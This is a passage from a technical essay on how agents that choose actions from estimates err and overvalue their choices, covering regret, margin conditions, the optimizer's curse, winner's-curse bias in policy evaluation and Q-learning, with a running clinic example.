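| Patients per treatment | s | Chance of choosing B | Expected recoveries lost per 1,000 later patients | The same, at the worst possible gap |
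|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.156 | 37% | 18.7 | 26.5 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 31% | 15.3 | 16.8 |
| 100 | 0.070 | 24% | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| 200 | 0.049 | 16% | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 1.2% | 0.6 | 3.8 |

The chance of a wrong choice falls to 1 percent when the gap is 2.33 times s, which takes about 1,050 patients per treatment. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so if B cured 59 percent of patients instead of 55, the clinic would need about 26,000 per treatment. A better rule would not reduce these numbers much, because Zhu and colleagues prove that any method for telling a small advantage from an equally small disadvantage needs a number of observations that grows in the same way.

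The formula for s assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent. A neural network computes both estimates from the same parameters, so their errors may be positively correlated, and the part they share cancels when the estimates are compared. With 50 patients per treatment and a correlation of 0.8, s would fall from 0.099 to 0.044, and the chance of choosing B would fall from 31 to 13 percent. If the errors tended to go in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.8, the chance would rise to 35 percent.

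An agent with a large data set can still often choose the wrong treatment for a small group of patients. Suppose it has 20,000 training cases, split evenly between the treatments. If it treats all patients alike, it has 10,000 cases for each treatment, and its chance of choosing B is less than one in a trillion. Now suppose that 1 percent of the patients have a blood disorder. Their recovery rates are the same 0.60 and 0.55, but the agent does not know this and estimates them separately. It has only 100 cases per treatment for this group, and its chance of choosing B is about 24 percent. If the whole population consisted of a hundred such groups, the agent would on average choose wrongly for about 24 of them. Pooling the groups would have helped here, but it would have made the agent choose wrongly for any group that really did better on B.

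*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) gives general bounds of this kind for learners that must do well on many groups at once. The expected loss within a group is at most of the order of (n × share)^(−a), where n is the number of cases, "share" is the group's share of the population, and the exponent a lies between 1/2 and 1, depending on how clear-cut the cases are. With 20,000 cases, the effective sample size for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population is therefore 200.

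### What a wrong choice costs

*Regret* is the expected value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one. In the clinic it is 0 if the agent gives A and 0.05 if it gives B. Averaged over the samples the agent might have received, it is

expected regret = gap × Φ(−gap/s)

Average regret is largest at an intermediate gap. When the gap is tiny, the agent is wrong almost half the time but loses almost nothing, and when it is large, the agent hardly ever makes a mistake, though each one would lose a lot. Writing x for gap/s turns the formula into s × xΦ(−x). Setting its derivative to zero gives Φ(−x) = xφ(x), where φ is the normal density, so x ≈ 0.75. At a gap of about 0.75 s, the agent chooses wrongly 23 percent of the time and loses about 0.17 s on average. For the patients with the blood disorder, the worst possible gap would be 0.052, which is very close to their actual gap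 of 0.05.

Whatever the two recovery rates are, s is at most 0.707/√n, so expected regret is at most about 0.12/√n. This limit falls slowly (see the last column of the table) because the gap with the highest expected regret shrinks as the data grow. With 1,000 patients per treatment, that gap is 0.017. For any fixed gap, expected regret eventually falls much faster.

An average over samples can hide how much the outcome varies between them. With 200 patients per treatment, the expected loss is 7.8 recoveries per thousand, but about 84 percent of clinics would lose none and the rest would lose 50. Barnhard, Opocher and Singh (2026), in *Stable Policy Learning*, object to judging a learning method by its average alone, since a policymaker usually gets one sample and may find a bad policy hard to reverse. They propose learning a decision from each of many subsamples, counting each decision as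 a vote, and giving each treatment to a share of patients equal to its share of the votes. This gives the same expected outcome as learning from a single subsample, with less variation. However, each vote is less accurate than a decision based on all the data would be, and even an observer who knows all the votes can no longer predict which treatment a particular patient will get.

### More than two actions

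When there are several inferior actions, the agent errs if the estimate for any of them comes out above the estimate for the best. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a rule known as the *union bound*. So

P(wrong choice) ≤ Σ Φ(−Δᵢ/sᵢ)

where Δᵢ is the amount by which action i is worse than the best, and sᵢ is the standard error of that difference. Suppose the clinic has A and nine rivals that each cure 55 percent, with 1,000 patients per treatment. The bound is nine times 1.2 percent, or about 11 percent. The actual chance is about 7 percent, because the mistakes overlap: one unlucky sample for A helps all nine rivals at once.

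This bound guarantees at most a 1 percent chance of error with about 1,825 patients per treatment when there are ten treatments, and about 2,700 when there are a hundred. The number of patients needed per treatment grows only with the logarithm of the number of treatments.

If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many actions there are. The best action's estimate is at least its true value minus ε. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, so the chosen action's estimate is at least as high as that, and its true value is at most ε below its estimate. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves this bound for treatment rules separately in every situation, with ties allowed.

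When an agent chooses from a finite list of options, its loss is either zero or at least the gap in value between the best option and the next best. If the loss is guaranteed to be smaller than the gap, it must therefore be zero. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) applies this to an agent that chooses among finitely many policies using an approximation to a universal predictor like Solomonoff's. Once the approximation error falls below a threshold proportional to the square of the gap, the agent picks a policy with the highest value on the list under the ideal predictor. The list must be restricted because an agent free to randomise could mix a little of a worse policy into the best one, which would make the gap arbitrarily small.

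When a doctor chooses a dose rather than a drug, there is no action gap, because some slightly different dose is always almost as good as the best. For such choices, Wang and colleagues replace the gap with a measure of how quickly value falls as the choice moves away from the best one. Suppose that a dose at distance d from the best one loses c × d² in value, and that the agent's error changes with the dose at a steady rate λ. This error shifts the peak of the agent's estimated curve by λ/(2c), so the agent loses c × (λ/(2c))², or λ²/(4c). If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

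In general, the loss near the best dose may grow as the distance from it raised to a power p (2 in this example). Wang and colleagues show that if the loss grows at least this steeply for every patient, regret shrinks at least as fast as n^(−p/(2(p − q))), where q, a number between 0 and 1 (here 1), measures how smoothly the error varies across doses. When the errors at neighbouring doses are unrelated, q is 0 and the rate drops to 1/√n. Patients with nearly flat curves impose a separate limit. If the share of patients with steepness below t is at most proportional to t^(1/m), regret may shrink no faster than n^(−(m + 1)/2m). No guarantee for this kind of agent can improve on the slower of the two rates by more than a logarithmic factor.

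### When few situations are close calls

So far the gap has been a single number. In a real population it varies from patient to patient, and an agent's average regret depends on how many of them are close calls. The usual way to limit this number is the *margin condition*, which requires that for some constants C and α, and every t > 0,

P(0 < gap ≤ t) ≤ C × tᵅ

A larger α means fewer small gaps. With α = 0, the condition allows any population. With α = 1, the share of patients with a gap below t shrinks at least as fast as t. With α = ∞, no gap lies between zero and some minimum size.

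Regret shrinks faster than estimation error when few situations have a small gap in value between the best and second-best options. Suppose the gap is at most t in no more than a fraction Ct^α of situations, with α > 0, and no estimate misses by more than ε. The agent can then choose wrongly only where the gap is at most 2ε, which is at most C(2ε)^α of situations. Each mistake loses at most 2ε in value, so average regret is at most C(2ε)^(1+α). With α = 1, halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter.

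In a hypothetical clinic with many kinds of patient, A has a higher recovery rate for all of them, by amounts that range evenly from 0 to 0.20. If the agent has 200 records per treatment for each kind, it chooses wrongly for about 9.8 percent of patients and loses 3.0 recoveries per thousand patients. With 800 records, it chooses wrongly for 4.9 percent and loses 0.8 per thousand. Quadrupling the data halves the number of mistakes. It also halves the average loss per mistake, because the remaining mistakes involve patients for whom the treatments differ less.

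Farahmand observed a similar speed-up in a chain of 500 states, where an agent calculated the value of each action over repeated rounds. Each round multiplied the error in its values by 0.95 and the loss from acting on them by about 0.95^1.85, so 50 rounds reduce the error 13-fold and the loss 115-fold. The errors came from stopping the calculation early, but the bound that explains the speed-up does not depend on their source.

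The margin argument comes from work on classification, where the agent's action is to guess a yes-or-no label. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, refuted the conjecture that plug-in rules are generally worse than rules chosen directly for making few mistakes on the training data. Earlier bounds had suggested that plug-in rules learn slowly. If the chance of a "yes" depends on d measurements and varies with smoothness β, the regret of a suitable plug-in rule is at most of the order of n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)). This bound requires every region of the population to have a reasonable share of the cases. When some kinds of case are very rare, the best possible guarantee is n^(−β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d)), which is never faster than 1/n.

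For two measurements, with d = 2, β = 2 and α = 1 where a margin applies, the rates compare as follows:

| Assumptions | Order of regret | Data needed to cut the bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| No margin condition | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as much |
| Margin condition, with very rare kinds of case | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| Margin condition, no very rare kinds | n^(−2/3) | 32 times as much |

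If no gap lies below some minimum size, regret can shrink exponentially in n. Audibert and Tsybakov also found rates between 1/n and exponential, but these hold only for rather special populations. If no kind of case is very rare, these rates cannot hold for a population in which the better answer switches from "yes" to "no" somewhere in its interior. This excludes, for example, a clinic where A suits younger patients and B suits older ones, with a gradual change in between.

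*Faster Rates for Policy Learning* (Luedtke and Chambaz, 2017) states the result for two treatments. If the agent's estimate of A's advantage over B is never off by more than ε, its regret is at most of the order of ε^(1+α). If ε is only the root-mean-square error, the exponent drops to 2(1+α)/(2+α), which for α = 1 is 4/3 instead of 2. The result assumes that every kind of patient had at least some fixed chance of receiving each treatment.

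They also prove, without a margin condition, that if an agent picks the rule with the highest estimated value from a limited class of rules, its regret in any one population shrinks faster than 1/√n. However, the sample size at which this faster decline begins depends on the population and can be arbitrarily large. A guarantee that covers all populations at once is still no better than 1/√n. The clinic's table has the same pattern, with a fixed gap in one column and the worst gap for each sample size in the next.

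Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021) study agents that choose among finitely many actions over many steps. In *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they show that if the error in the estimated values shrinks as 1/√n, regret shrinks as n^(−(1+α)/2). They argue that α should generally be 1 when situations vary continuously, so that regret shrinks as 1/n. The 1/n result assumes that values are linear in known features and that the data cover those features well. In a simulation with 64 to 512 observations, regret shrank roughly as n^(−0.96), with a 75 percent confidence interval of ±0.08 on the exponent.

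A finite set of situations always has a smallest nonzero gap, so the theory of Hu and colleagues gives an exponential rate. But they note that this gap can be very small, so the rate may be of little practical use. If the gap is 0.001, the agent needs about 2.6 million patients per treatment to reduce the chance of a wrong choice in that situation to 1 percent.

Some agents cannot benefit from a favourable margin. *Distributionally robust* agents choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over a range of populations similar to the one in the data. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) gives an algorithm for this whose regret shrinks as 1/√n. The algorithm's bias is of the same order, which would cancel any gain from the margin, and a faster rate required a different algorithm.

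### Close calls that matter to someone else

This suggests that agents err mainly where little is at stake. In the slides for the 2011 paper, Farahmand sums up the choice between two nearly equal options as "Not a big deal if we choose the wrong one!" This has to be true for the agent's own utility, because an agent that chooses wrongly loses exactly the difference in utility between the two options.

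Even so, the faster rates apply to losses averaged over situations, and they depend on the kind of average. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) shows that the exponent on the error is 1 + α/p, where a larger p gives more weight to large losses, and proves that this exponent cannot be improved. For a plain average, p is 1 and the exponent is the familiar 1 + α. For a root-mean-square loss, p is 2, which halves the improvement over an exponent of 1. As p grows further, the improvement shrinks toward zero.

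An observer may also care more about certain situations than the agent's designers did. Under Farahmand's theorem, the observer can choose how much each situation counts, but the limit on regret then includes a factor that depends on how far the chosen weights exceed the actual frequencies. If an observer gives half of all the weight to the 1 percent of patients with the blood disorder, the limit can be 50 times as high.

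A wrong choice between nearly equal treatments can still be a substantial loss to an observer who cares about something the agent's utility leaves out. Suppose that B leaves one patient in ten addicted, that the agent counts only recoveries, and that the observer considers an addiction as bad as a failure to recover. Each time the agent wrongly chooses B, the observer loses A's advantage in recovery rate plus 0.10. In the clinic where that advantage ranges from 0 to 0.20, an agent with 200 records per treatment for each kind of patient loses 3.0 recoveries per thousand patients by its own standard, while the observer loses the equivalent of 12.9. With 800 records, the agent loses 0.8 and the observer 5.7. More data reduce both losses, but the agent's falls by a larger proportion, and the remaining mistakes increasingly matter only to the observer.

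Audibert and Tsybakov's bounds differ in the same way, with the bound on regret shrinking as ε^(1+α) and the bound on the share of wrong choices shrinking only as εᵅ. An observer who loses about the same amount from every mistake, whatever the agent's gap, has to rely on the slower bound. The faster bound is enough only if the observer's loss from a wrong choice never exceeds a fixed multiple of the agent's.

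Neither bound covers exact ties, because the margin condition counts only gaps above zero. If A and B cure the same share of some group, the agent has no regret whichever it chooses, but an observer without the records can only guess whether these patients will get the addictive drug. More records do not make the choice easier to predict, because each treatment is about equally likely to come out ahead with a thousand records or a billion.

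## Why the chosen action is usually overvalued

An agent can choose the right treatment and still overestimate it. In the unlucky clinic, the agent gave B because 65 percent of B's patients had recovered in its records, but B cures only 55 percent. That agent had bad luck, but errors about the chosen action are usually overestimates. A treatment is more likely to have the highest estimate when its records overstate how well it works, so the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value of that action. This happens even when each estimate, taken alone, is right on average.

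### The optimizer's curse

In 1984, Harrison and March used the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between a decision's outcome and what the decision maker expected. Smith and Winkler showed in 2006 that anyone who always takes the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, a tendency they called the *optimizer's curse*. Many writers call it the winner's curse, after the bidder who wins an auction by overestimating the value of the prize.

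*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen action with the action that is truly best. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the best action's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as high as the best action's error. The best action's error averages zero because the agent did not use the data to pick that action out, so the chosen action's error must average zero or more.

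In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This average is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. An artificial intelligence textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about 2 for thirty options.

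The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because the agent then takes the best one more often. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in their simulation made the disappointment look too small. In a correction of 2007, Smith and Winkler raised the figure for Δ = 1 from 0.22 to 0.54 and the figure for Δ = 2 from 0.05 to 0.21. At Δ = 2 the agent picks the best option 92 percent of the time and still overvalues its choice by a fifth of a standard deviation. (Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years after the correction, reproduce the old figures.)

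The chosen action is less overvalued when the options' estimates share the same errors. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the agent chooses an option with such an estimate. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and the bias disappears.

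### Overvaluation in the clinic

With two actions, the average overvaluation of the chosen action has a simple formula. Let e_A and e_B be the errors in the two estimates, each averaging zero over all samples. The agent overvalues its choice by e_A in samples that lead it to A and by e_B in samples that lead it to B. Because e_B averages zero, its contribution to that average from the samples that lead to B is the negative of its contribution from those that lead to A. The average overvaluation is therefore the average of e_A − e_B over all samples, counting the difference as zero in samples that lead to B.

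This difference is roughly normal with standard deviation s, the standard error of the comparison between the treatments, and the agent gives A whenever it is above −gap. Adding up the part of the normal curve beyond that point gives

expected overvaluation = s × φ(gap/s)

where φ is again the normal density. For two equally good options whose estimates each have a standard deviation of 1, s is 1.41 and the formula gives 0.56, as in Smith and Winkler's simulation. For the clinic it gives the second column below. The third repeats the expected regret.

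| Patients per treatment | Average overvaluation of the chosen treatment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |

The agent overvalues its choice more when the choice is wrong. With 200 patients per treatment, it overvalues A by about 0.007 on average when it rightly gives A, and B by about 0.038 when it wrongly gives B. The 16 percent of agents that choose wrongly account for half of the total overvaluation, so a high estimate is poor evidence that a choice is right. The agent also tends to overestimate the action gap. With 20 patients per treatment, the leading treatment appears to be ahead by 0.13 on average, although the true gap is 0.05.

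### A wrong expectation and a wrong choice

Overvaluation and regret are separate harms. A clinic that expects 65 recoveries per hundred and gets 55 may have too few beds, even if no other treatment would have done better. In the case of three worthless options, the agent is always disappointed but never chooses badly, because no option is better than the others.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) connects the two harms by an identity. The amount by which the agent overvalues its chosen action equals its regret plus the amount by which its highest estimate exceeds the best action's true value. In the clinic with 20 patients per treatment, the average overvaluation is 0.059, of which 0.019 is regret and 0.040 is the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds A's true rate.

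Many remedies correct the agent's expectation but leave its choice unchanged or make it worse. Sample splitting, for example, uses half the records to pick a treatment and the other half to estimate its recovery rate. The estimate is right on average because the second half played no part in the selection. But the agent now has less data for its choice, and choosing with 100 patients per treatment instead of 200 raises its expected regret from 7.8 to 11.8 recoveries per thousand later patients.

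Another remedy, the bootstrap, resamples the agent's records many times, measures how much selection inflates the winning action's estimated value in each sample, and subtracts the average inflation from the original estimate. The agent still chooses the action with the highest original estimate, so its regret does not change.

Berman and colleagues compared nine correction methods, several of them variants of the bootstrap, in simulated experiments. *Cross-fitting*, a version of sample splitting that swaps the two halves and averages the results, gave the least biased estimates when the treatments were nearly equal, but the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. Choosing the treatment with the highest share in the full sample gave the lowest regret in all of these experiments. It also did so in simulations modelled on a commercial platform for testing web pages, where each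 experiment compared two to ten variations and 82 percent of the variations had no effect.

An agent that must also decide how much to do can still lower its regret by adjusting its estimates. *Post-Experiment Decisions* (He, Yang and Zhang, 2026) considers a retailer that tries self-checkout in a few shops, then decides whether to install it everywhere and how much stock each shop should hold. The best adjustment can go in either direction. If the payoff flattens out as the true effect grows, bad surprises lower the payoff more than good ones raise it, so the retailer should demand stronger evidence before installing. If the payoff rises more and more steeply, the retailer should accept weaker evidence. Both the installation decision and the stock level may need adjusting, and the adjustments shrink in proportion to 1/n.

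### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, in which the agent starts from a prior over the true values, updates it on the estimates, and ranks the actions by their posterior means. An action's posterior mean is its expected true value given the estimates. Because the choice depends only on those estimates, it adds no information beyond what is already in the posterior, so the expected surprise is zero.

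This argument holds only if the true values behave like draws from the prior. Suppose the clinic's agent uses a Beta(10, 10) prior, which has a mean of 0.50 and counts as much as data from 20 patients. With 20 patients per treatment, the agent would undervalue its choice by about 0.01 on average, instead of overvaluing it by 0.059, because both treatments are better than the prior mean.

When every action has the same amount of data, shrinking the estimates towards a common mean doesn't change their ranking. In the unlucky clinic, the Beta(10, 10) prior turns 11 and 13 recoveries out of 20 into estimates of 21/40 = 0.525 for A and 23/40 = 0.575 for B. The agent still wrongly gives B, but it now expects a recovery rate much closer to the true 0.55.

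The prior can change the ranking when the options have unequal amounts of data. Suppose one treatment cured 13 of 20 patients and another cured 300 of 500. The plug-in agent prefers the first, by 0.65 to 0.60. An agent that uses the same prior estimates 23/40 = 0.575 and 310/520 = 0.596, so it prefers the second. It should not be very confident, since the posterior probability that the second treatment is better is only about 60 percent. A prior centred on 0.50 reverses this ranking only if it has the weight of at least 11 patients.

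A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a more extreme case. Each of ten boxes has a label estimating how many gold coins it holds. The estimate on the first box, 50, is nearly exact. The other nine estimates are very noisy, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so someone who takes the box marked 60 gets about five fewer coins than the first box holds.

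Ben-Haim and several of the commenters ask where the prior should come from. If the agent has estimates for many similar actions, it can infer a prior from how widely they are spread, a method called *empirical Bayes*. A common version multiplies each estimate's distance from the overall mean by v/(v + SE²), where v is the variance of the true values and SE is the standard error of that estimate. Any spread beyond what the standard errors alone would produce is evidence about v. Two treatments provide almost no such evidence.

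In *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty*, Moon (2026) applied empirical Bayes to estimates of the benefits and costs of 127 government policies. Shifting money between policies according to the resulting shrunken estimates raised estimated welfare, while using the raw estimates lowered it. Moon also proves that as the number of policies grows, the empirical Bayes choice gets arbitrarily close to the choice of a planner who knows the true prior. The plug-in choice, which uses the raw estimates, can fail to do so because adding policies doesn't make each policy's own estimate less noisy.

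### Gains that did not exist

The curse is most dangerous when the same model is used both to choose actions and to predict how well they will work. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that estimate a model from data, use it to improve a decision, and report the size of the improvement. A language model and then the researchers screened 875 search results, leaving 55 such papers. In 53 of them, the reported improvement came from a model's predictions about decisions that nobody had made, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions. Many gave no justification for this. Of the 53, 25 cited the model's accuracy, 19 its stability when fitted to different subsets of the data, and 7 its calibration.

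To see how far such estimates could mislead, Bastani and colleagues simulated a problem on which two research groups had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent. An agency assigns refugees to towns and wants as many as possible to find work within 90 days. In the simulation, 43 towns had limited places, and past refugees had been assigned to them at random. Each refugee's chance of finding a job was the average of one number that depended on the refugee and another that depended on the town, so switching from one town to another changed every refugee's chance by the same amount. All assignments that filled every place therefore led to the same expected number of jobs.

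Bastani and colleagues trained models on 33,000 past refugees, then used the same models both to assign 1,000 new refugees and to predict how much employment would rise as a result. They repeated the assignment and evaluation 250 times. The true gain was zero each time, but boosted decision trees, the type of model in one of the original studies, predicted gains of around 60 percent. The other two types, a penalised regression and a random forest, predicted smaller gains.

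These models made accurate predictions for refugees in the places where past refugees had gone. But an accuracy test averages over all the historical cases, while the assignment program searches for the pairs of refugee and town with the highest predictions, which include the pairs whose outcomes the model overestimates most. If such pairs are rare in the data, large errors on them barely affect the accuracy score.

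Re-estimating the gains with models trained on resampled versions of the data did not reliably help. The false gain was at least as large as before with penalised regression, and smaller but still substantial with boosted trees. With random forests, most of it disappeared in this simulation, but in others the estimates had sizeable errors in both directions.

Training the second model on an entirely separate sample would deal with the ordinary winner's curse, in which chance errors in the data inflate the chosen action's estimated value. Bastani and colleagues construct two examples in which even that fails. In one, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose until just before the maximum dose, then falls abruptly to zero. A straight line fits almost all the data well, so a linear model recommends the maximum dose and predicts nearly the highest possible benefit, but the patient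 gets none. If the fall begins at 99 percent of the maximum dose, the model's root-mean-square error is under 6 percent of the peak benefit. A second linear model trained on any amount of fresh data would fit the same line and predict the same benefit.

The other example concerns *regularisation*, which keeps a model's parameters close to zero so that it does not fit noise. Suppose that schooling helps refugees equally in two towns, but almost all past refugees went to the second. The data show clearly that schooling helps there but contain little evidence about the first town. A regularised model attributes half of the benefit to an effect of schooling everywhere and half to an extra effect in the second town. It therefore underestimates how badly unschooled refugees will do in the first town, and assigns them there. A model trained on separate data makes the same error, so it also predicts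 that this assignment improves outcomes.

The causes respond differently to more data:

| Cause of the false gain | Does it vanish with unlimited data? | Does a second model, trained on separate data, remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance errors in the data | Yes | Yes |
| Regularisation | Yes | No |
| A model that cannot express the truth | No | No |

The first two are finite-sample effects, though only the first is estimation error in the sense of chance variation. Regularisation produces the same error in every sample until there are enough data to weaken the penalty. To make that error persist at every sample size, Bastani and colleagues had to make placements in the first town increasingly rare as the data grew. In the refugee simulation, they attribute the penalised regression's false gains mainly to its inability to represent the true relationship. They expect the false gains of the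 other two types to shrink with more data.

*Inverse probability weighting* is a safer check that uses no model of outcomes. It uses only the refugees who happened to go where the new policy would have sent them, and weights each by one over the probability of that placement. Its estimates are right on average if those probabilities are known. With 43 towns, however, few refugees match, and in the simulation the estimates were too noisy to show whether the policy worked.

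The simulation shows that the method can produce large estimated gains when there are none, but Bastani and colleagues say it does not prove the published policies useless. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who include the researchers behind one of the original studies, reanalyzed the real records. In those records, 33.7 percent of refugees had found work. The original models predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points, and inverse probability weighting gave 14.2 (95 percent interval −0.4 to 28.8). On newer data, the models predicted a gain of 8.4 points and the weighting gave 4.3 (interval −7.0 to 15.7).

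Most of Bansak and colleagues' other checks gave intervals above zero, and they conclude that the gains are not a product of the winner's curse. They suggest that their models may have pulled extreme predictions towards the mean strongly enough to cancel it. That is plausible, and the estimates do not look systematically inflated, but the intervals are wide enough that the true gain could be half the predicted size.

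### The same bias in Q-learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning encountered this problem decades ago. *Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate among the actions available next. That highest estimate is usually discounted a little because it concerns future rewards. It also tends to be too high, and the update passes the excess on to the estimate for the earlier action.

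A wrong expectation can lead to a wrong choice. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or enter a room with ten actions, all worth zero. If its estimates for those ten actions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds 1 about 82 percent of the time, and the agent then enters the room. With only one action in the room, it would enter 16 percent of the time. Rooms with many barely explored actions look attractive because there are more chances for the agent to overestimate one of them.

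In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed a remedy called *double Q-learning*, which he and colleagues later applied to deep networks that play Atari games. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experiences. One set is used to pick the best next action and the other to estimate its value. In the room with ten worthless actions, that estimate would correctly average zero. As with sample splitting, each set learns from only part of the data. The method also tends to underestimate the best action's value when the actions differ in value, because the first set sometimes picks a worse action and the second set's estimate reflects that action's lower value.

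When an agent stores its values separately in a table, the original bias fades as the agent keeps trying every action. The bias matters most while data are scarce, or when a neural network's errors do not average out.

### When large errors are common

The errors so far have been normally distributed, or close to it, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Errors in recovery rates estimated from independent patients follow this pattern. Errors in estimates of profits or damages often don't, because a single freak event or misplaced decimal point can dominate an average. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme errors become rarer only slowly as their size increases.

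This changes what a high estimate means. Take many options whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Compare normal errors of standard deviation 1 with errors from a *Cauchy distribution*, a heavy-tailed curve, scaled so that half of them lie between −1 and 1. Averaging over the posterior gives:

| Estimate | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, Cauchy errors |
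|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |

With normal errors, an option's expected true value is half its estimate, however high the estimate is. With Cauchy errors, an estimate of 20 is almost certainly a mistake and provides very little information about the option. A Bayesian agent that knew its errors were Cauchy would prefer an option with an estimate of 2 to one with an estimate of 20, even if both estimates came from the same amount of data. The rule that shrinkage preserves the ranking of equally precise estimates therefore fails when errors have heavy tails.

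Searching through more options stops helping when the errors follow a Cauchy distribution. The option with the highest estimate then has an average true value of about 0.06 when there are a hundred options and about 0.006 when there are a thousand, compared with about 1.8 and 2.3 when the errors are normal. As the number of options grows, it becomes more certain that the highest estimate is due to an extreme Cauchy error, so the agent comes closer to choosing at random.

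### Calibration for the chosen action

An agent that makes many decisions can also correct its expectations by checking them against results. A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. To prevent the curse, the agent needs to be calibrated among the cases in which it would choose a given action, not just over the historical data. The models in the refugee simulation were checked for calibration on randomly placed refugees, but the assignment program then selected pairs for which the models were too optimistic.

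Suppose a clinic treats many kinds of patient, giving A to some and B to others. It sets aside some records in which a lottery assigned the treatment, and looks at the patients who received A and for whom the agent would also choose A. If the agent predicted an average recovery rate of 68% for these patients and only 63% recovered, it should lower its predictions for A in such cases by 5 percentage points, and then do the same check and correction for B. The corrections may change some of the agent's choices, so the clinic has to repeat the check on the new choices. Once predictions match results for each chosen treatment, the average disappointment is gone, apart from sampling error in the check.

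Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call forecasts *decision calibrated*, roughly, if the loss they predict for the choices of each decision maker in a stated family equals the true loss on average. Calibrating the whole predicted distribution would achieve this for every decision maker, but the number of samples needed may grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. If the decision makers have only a limited number of actions, polynomial growth is enough. In tests on images of skin lesions and everyday objects, the method led to better decisions and more accurate estimates of their losses than existing ways of recalibrating a network.

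Decision calibration also gives some protection against bad choices, because no decision maker in the family could do better on average by using another member's rule. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves a stronger result. If an agent knows only that its forecasts are decision calibrated, acting as if they were true gives the best worst-case guarantee.

These guarantees apply to average results over many cases, and to decision rules that use only the forecast. According to *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a calibrated model makes the agent's performance predictable, but the agent's choices are generally optimal only on average.

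*Conformal Predictive Distributions for Contextual Order Fulfillment Optimization* (Ye et al., 2026) gives an example in which a firm can ship each order from either of two warehouses. For half the orders, the first warehouse is always on time and the second always late. For the other half, it is the reverse. The firm's forecast ignores which kind of order it has and gives both warehouses a 50 percent chance of being late, which is exactly calibrated. Suppose a late delivery costs 10 and using the second warehouse costs an extra 1. The firm always ships from the first warehouse and pays an average of 5 per order, as it expected. If it had chosen the warehouse based on the kind of order, it would have paid an average of 0.5.

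## Familiar situations with rarely tried actions

In most of the examples so far, the clinic had equal numbers of records for the two treatments. Real records are seldom so balanced, because whoever chose each treatment usually chose the one they already preferred. A kind of patient can therefore be very common in the data while one of the treatments is rare for that kind. *Coverage of actions* is how often each action appears in the data for each situation.

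Suppose the clinic could get only a few doses of B and drew lots for them, so that of 1,000 recorded patients, 980 took A and 20 took B. The lottery keeps the comparison fair, so only chance can mislead the agent. The standard error is 0.016 for A's share, 0.111 for B's, and 0.112 for the difference. By the wrong-choice formula, Φ(−0.05/0.112), the plug-in agent wrongly gives B about 33 percent of the time. If the same 1,000 patients had been split evenly, the chance of a wrong choice would be 5.5 percent. Adding records of patients who took A hardly helps. With a million patients on A and 20 on B, the chance is still 33 percent.

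A check on whether the next patient resembles those in the training data would find nothing unusual, even though similar patients in the data rarely received the proposed treatment.

### When an action never appears

Bellot and colleagues require that recorded behaviour include every action. This is part of a condition called *positivity*, under which every combination of situation, action and outcome has a probability above zero. The recovery rate of treatment B for a certain kind of patient is the probability that such a patient takes B and recovers, divided by the probability that such a patient takes B. If no such patient ever takes B, this is zero divided by zero, and the records are consistent with any recovery rate.

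A *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation, violates positivity. Bellot and colleagues suggest that positivity may still be a reasonable assumption if the agent explores for a while before it commits. But an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to randomise once it has stopped learning. From then on, its behaviour shows which treatment it prefers, but not what the other treatment would have done.

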